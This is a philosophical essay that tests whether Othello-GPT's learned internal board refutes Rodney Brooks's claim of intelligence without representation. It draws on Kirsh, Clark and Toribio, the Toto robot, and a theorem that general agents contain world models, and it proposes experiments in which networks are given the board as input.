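Brooks accepts some internal states that carry information about the world. He says that his robot Allen had an internal representation, in which sonar echoes stood for forces. In an early reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) points out that signals in the wires inside the robots also vary with things outside, such as edges. If that is enough for representation, he argues, then Brooks accepts representations too. On Kirsh's reading, Brooks rejects symbolic representations, whose parts a system can combine and rearrange like words in a sentence. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) also objects to organising a system as separate processing units that communicate through representations. He replaces these units with parallel "activity producers" that each deal directly with the world.

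The slogan can be read as a modest claim or a sweeping one. The modest claim is that an agent that can sense its surroundings often needs no stored copy of them. Herbert is good evidence for this, and the idea is still current in robotics. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) is mostly about robots that have world models, but it still asks whether an agent should have a complete one. It mentions machines that walk without a computer, purely through the interaction of their bodies with the ground.

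The sweeping claim is that intelligence in general needs no internal models. Brooks comes close to this when he writes that his group has, in principle, found the foundation of intelligence, and that the need for traditional symbolic representations soon disappears once a system is physically grounded. He argues partly from evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he infers that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its environment. He considers the opposite explanation, that progress sped up because people had acquired symbols, but answers it weakly, by pointing to the poor performance of symbol-based robots. Even if reasoning was easy to add, it might have been easy because the animals that acquired it already had internal models.

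Brooks also hedges his hypothesis, calling it empirical and saying that researchers will have to work out which new structures and abstractions particular domains require.

In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks writes that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess. He is defending his decision to work on other abilities first, not claiming that a system could play chess without a model of the board.

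### Tasks that looking cannot solve

Kirsh thinks Brooks's approach can go a long way. A robot that knows where and when to look can use the world as an external memory, retrieving facts through perception when it needs them. Kirsh gives a jigsaw puzzle as an example of a task that suits this approach. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the part of the puzzle already on the table, and a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one, so the solver doesn't need to think ahead.

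Kirsh argues that the approach stops working when a task requires knowledge that an agent can get only by recall or reasoning. Examples include predicting what other agents will do and taking precautions against dangers that are out of sight. Even making tea for guests involves planning, because the host has to work out how many cups to bring before starting to pour. Kirsh places chess, along with bridge and mathematics, at the opposite end of the scale from walking and juggling.

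The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio developed a similar objection in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They call two kinds of problem "representation-hungry". In the first, the agent has to deal with something absent, such as a past event or a merely possible situation. In the second, it has to respond to an abstract feature shared by things that have little in common physically, as when someone picks out everything in a room that belongs to one person.

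Othello-GPT's task appears to be representation-hungry in both ways. The input doesn't include the board, and a move's legality is an abstract feature of the transcript, since very different lists of moves can make the same move legal. Freeborn also stresses that legality depends on discs across the board, not on any simple local feature of the latest move.

Some philosophers reject the step from calling a problem "representation-hungry" to calling it impossible to solve without representations, because nobody has shown that other explanations must fail. The Othello networks don't settle that dispute, but they are what Brooks's critics Clark and Toribio gave reason to expect in 1994. Training rewarded only the right moves, and the networks developed an internal board anyway. Yuan and Søgaard found this in all seven language models they trained. The modest version of Brooks's claim gives no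 reason to expect a different result.

### Toto, a robot with a map

One of the robots in Brooks's own paper, Toto, had an internal map. Toto, which Maja Mataric built, used twelve sonars and a compass to find its way around an office. Its lowest behaviours avoided collisions and followed walls, and others recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, an unused behaviour became the "place" for it and linked itself to neighbouring places. Places became more active when they matched Toto's current position, so the map also recorded where the robot was.

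A person chose Toto's destination by pressing a button. Activation then spread from that place through the links in the map and guided the robot there. Mataric reports in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* that this method finds the shortest path in time proportional to the size of the map. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office. If Toto could not reach its goal, it updated the map and looked for another route.

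Brooks presents Toto as a success for his approach. Each place on Toto's map was a small active program, so there was no central data structure for a planner to consult. Toto still had an internal model of the office and used it to choose routes, so having and using such a model is not enough to refute Brooks. An argument from Othello-GPT must therefore either target the sweeping claim or show that the network's board is the central, symbolic kind of model that Brooks wanted to avoid.

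### The argument from Othello-GPT

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, connect the two subjects directly. They take Brooks to mean that all intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of the world, and they say that the success of agents trained without a model has largely supported him. They then cite the work of Li and colleagues on Othello as part of the growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models after all. They don't spell out how the Othello result counts against Brooks, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

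1. Brooks claims that a system can be competent without an internal model of its world.
2. Othello-GPT has an internal model of its world, namely the board.
3. Othello-GPT uses this board to predict moves.
4. Predicting Othello moves from a transcript is a task that Brooks's claim covers.
5. Therefore, Brooks's claim is false.

The first premise summarizes Brooks fairly, but it makes the argument invalid. The premise is only that competence without a model is possible, and one competent system that has a model can't refute that, just as crossing a city with a map doesn't show that nobody could cross it without one. The argument needs the stronger premise that no system could predict the moves well without a model of the board.

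The evidence for the stronger premise is mixed. One-layer Othello networks were fairly competent, usually making legal moves, without using the board that a probe could read from them. The full-size network's near-perfect record is hard to explain without a board, but nobody has proved that it requires one.

The second premise is true if "model" means a representation of the current position. It is less clear whether this is the kind of model that Brooks rejected. For Kirsh, a conceptual representation must let an agent apply one property to many subjects, as when somebody thinks of both apples and paint as red. He allows that a system could do this without anything that looks like a symbol. Othello-GPT's board comes close to this description, since a probe can use the same vector for "mine" on every square and still read the board accurately. But Kirsh also requires that an agent be able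 to consider combinations that are not the case. Othello-GPT responds sensibly to boards that no game could produce, but researchers have to insert those boards into its activations.

Richens and colleagues would reject the second premise on different grounds. They use "world model" only for something that predicts how the world will change, and they cite Li and colleagues' work as an example of the other usage, in which a representation of the state alone counts as one.

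The editing experiments are strong evidence for the third premise. Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt when its internal state changes already assumes that it has a causal model. The Othello studies avoid this problem because the researchers observed the result instead of assuming it, and the test could have failed, as it did for the one-layer networks.

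The fourth premise is the weakest. Brooks argues that a robot should look at the world instead of keeping a copy of it, but Othello-GPT has no board to look at. It is like a blindfold chess player, who has to remember the position because the board is out of sight. The network has none of the sensors and motors that the physical grounding hypothesis requires. Its input and output are typed, a kind Brooks sets aside, and he says in a footnote that his paper has nothing to do with neural networks.

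Repeated access to the current state of the world makes the slogan plausible, and Othello-GPT lacks that access whether its world is physical or software. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, argues that research on agents does not need physical robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. One could try to save the premise by extending this argument to count a game program as an agent in a software world. But a program in an operating system can list the files in a folder again whenever it needs to, while Othello-GPT has no equivalent command that would show it the board.

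The fourth premise is therefore true for the sweeping claim, which covers every task that takes intelligence, but not for the modest one. Othello-GPT is evidence against the sweeping claim, but Kirsh had already argued against it with everyday examples such as making tea.

### Whether the transcript is a world

A defender of the argument could reply that the transcript is Othello-GPT's world. It is always up to date, it contains everything needed to work out the board, and the network can access all of it at every move. The network could therefore, in principle, leave the information there and retrieve only what it needs for the next prediction. Nobody told it to build a board, yet gradient descent produced a solution that includes one. This counts against the general view behind the slogan, that internal models are resource-intensive and mostly unnecessary.

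The same fact also lends some support to Brooks's view. Othello-GPT recomputes the position at every move from a record of moves that stays available, and this record resembles the external memory in Kirsh's account of Brooks.

Neither comparison is exact. Retrieving information from an external memory is supposed to be easy, but the transcript doesn't list the colours of the discs, so looking at it more often would not help. The network also relies on the boards it partly computed at earlier moves, not just on the transcript.

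The network appears to compute the board with a bag of heuristics rather than a central procedure. This may seem to favour Brooks too, since he built Genghis similarly, out of many direct links between sensors and motors.

Unlike the parts of Brooks's robots, Othello-GPT's rules share their results. In Brooks's original design, each small machine had its own registers, which the others could not share, and Herbert's modules did not communicate internally at all. Othello-GPT's rules all add their results to the residual stream, where every later layer can read them. After the middle layers, a probe can read all 64 squares from a single vector. Genghis had no comparable central record of its leg positions. The network supports Brooks's view that simple parts can produce complex behaviour without a central controller, but not his view that they can do so without a shared model.

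Two other details fit Brooks's outlook better. He held that a useful description depends on the task, and Kirsh adds that the cues a creature needs usually depend on its own point of view, such as "to my right" instead of "north of the door". Othello-GPT labels discs as mine or yours, the distinction the rules of legal play require, although it represents the squares from no particular point of view. Late in the game, the network often reaches the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board, so it seems to rely on simpler cues when they are enough.

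Recent work on embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on having a body, has moved away from Brooks on the main point. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) holds that living organisms do have world models, which they acquire through perception and action. Brain circuits that first evolved to control movement can later run "detached" from it and support abstract thought. The paper argues that human language grows out of such models, whereas current AI often uses knowledge from language as the basis for everything else. By this standard, Othello-GPT's fault is how it acquired its model, not that it has one. It learned only from records of what players did and has never made a move and seen the result.

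### Agents that can see everything

Richens and colleagues have a stronger argument against the sweeping claim, and it doesn't depend on Othello. They prove that certain agents must have a model, whereas the Othello argument lacks such a proof. Their proof also applies to agents that always see the full state of their environment, the agents for which Brooks's advice should work best.

They consider an agent that receives goals and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as the steps of repairing a machine. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. The model in question is a set of transition probabilities. Each one is the chance $p$ that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues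 prove that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate $q$ of each $p$ that satisfies

$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

The method makes the agent choose between two goals. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities, and many such choices narrow them down. Suppose an action works half the time. If an agent does as well as possible on goals with 51 subgoals, its choices reveal that probability to within 0.1. If it achieves only half the best possible success rate, goals with 101 subgoals give the same precision.

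Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

The theorem also has a limit that is consistent with Brooks's view. If an agent pursues only goals that it must reach at the next step, its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs no predictive model. Many of Herbert's behaviours look like this, since each responds to what its sensors detect at that moment. Looking at the world can therefore be enough for immediate reactions, but not for reliably reaching distant goals of many different kinds.

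Brooks could still reply that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues say so themselves. A large collection of reflexes that together reached every goal would satisfy the theorem, and Brooks might well be happy to call that intelligence without representation. The editing experiments are stronger in this respect, because they show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board. Unlike the theorem, however, the Othello studies do not show that a model is necessary.

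The theorem also does not apply directly to Othello, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and an Othello board never returns to an earlier position. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which Othello-GPT does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. But Othello-GPT is given no goals and predicts only the next move.

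### Showing the network the board

The fourth premise fails because Othello-GPT does not receive the board as input, so the obvious experiment is to give a network the board. Finding the legal moves would then be much like Kirsh's jigsaw, because it would require no information about the past or the future.

Some existing studies come close to the missing experiment. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) treats a game as a simulator that has a hidden state and shows an observation at each step. In Othello, the observation is a move. In a second environment, Rayworld, it is an image of two moving discs. The study varies the rules in Othello, including a version in which a move flips 0.27 discs on average instead of 2.2, but it varies what the observation reveals only in Rayworld. The missing experiment would vary what the observation reveals in Othello.

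Some existing chess models receive the position as input, but they don't always use it properly. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) compares models trained on a million chess puzzles. In one test, a single piece changes so that a different move becomes best. An image-generating model kept its old move in 48.1% of cases, and a vision-language model did so in 61.1%. The "appropriately" in Brooks's condition is evidently hard to satisfy even when the input includes the board.

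A direct test would be to train three networks of the same size on the same synthetic Othello games. The first would receive only the transcript, as Othello-GPT does. The second would receive the transcript, the current board and the player to move. The third would receive only the board and the player to move, to show how well a network can do without the transcript. The test would show whether the second network still computes its own board from the moves.

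When a network receives both the moves and the board, an ordinary probe cannot show whether the network also calculates the board from the moves, because the probe could read the board straight from the input. Testing this requires a board that contradicts the moves. After F5 F6, for example, the disc on E5 is white and Black can play E6. Suppose the network receives these moves with a false board on which E5 is black. If it relies on the supplied board, it should drop E6 from its predictions and add C3 and G7, which are legal only on the false board. If it relies on its own calculation from the moves, it should keep E6.

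The network might also compute a board from the moves but not use it. Researchers could test this by giving it boards from unrelated games and training a probe to read the position implied by the transcript. The input board would not help the probe, but only a score well above Garg's floor of about 80% would show that the network had computed the flips itself.

If the modest claim is right, a network that always sees the correct board would not compute its own, because it would gain nothing by doing so. Some indirect support comes from the networks trained on two versions of Othello, which tracked a second board only where training often rewarded them for it. If a network shown the board did not compute another, Othello-GPT's board would be a result of having to play without seeing one, and would not be evidence against the modest claim. If the network computed its own board anyway, the modest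 claim would be harder to defend, because a stored copy would have appeared in the conditions where Brooks thought it unnecessary.

Researchers could also hide the board on a share of moves during training and gradually increase that share. This would test the other half of Brooks's condition, "often enough", by showing how rarely a network can receive the board as input before it starts to represent the board internally.

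None of these versions would test the sweeping claim, because legal moves depend only on the current position. A test would need a task that depends on future positions, such as choosing a move that leaves the opponent with no legal reply. The network would see the whole current board but would still need some way to work out the next one.
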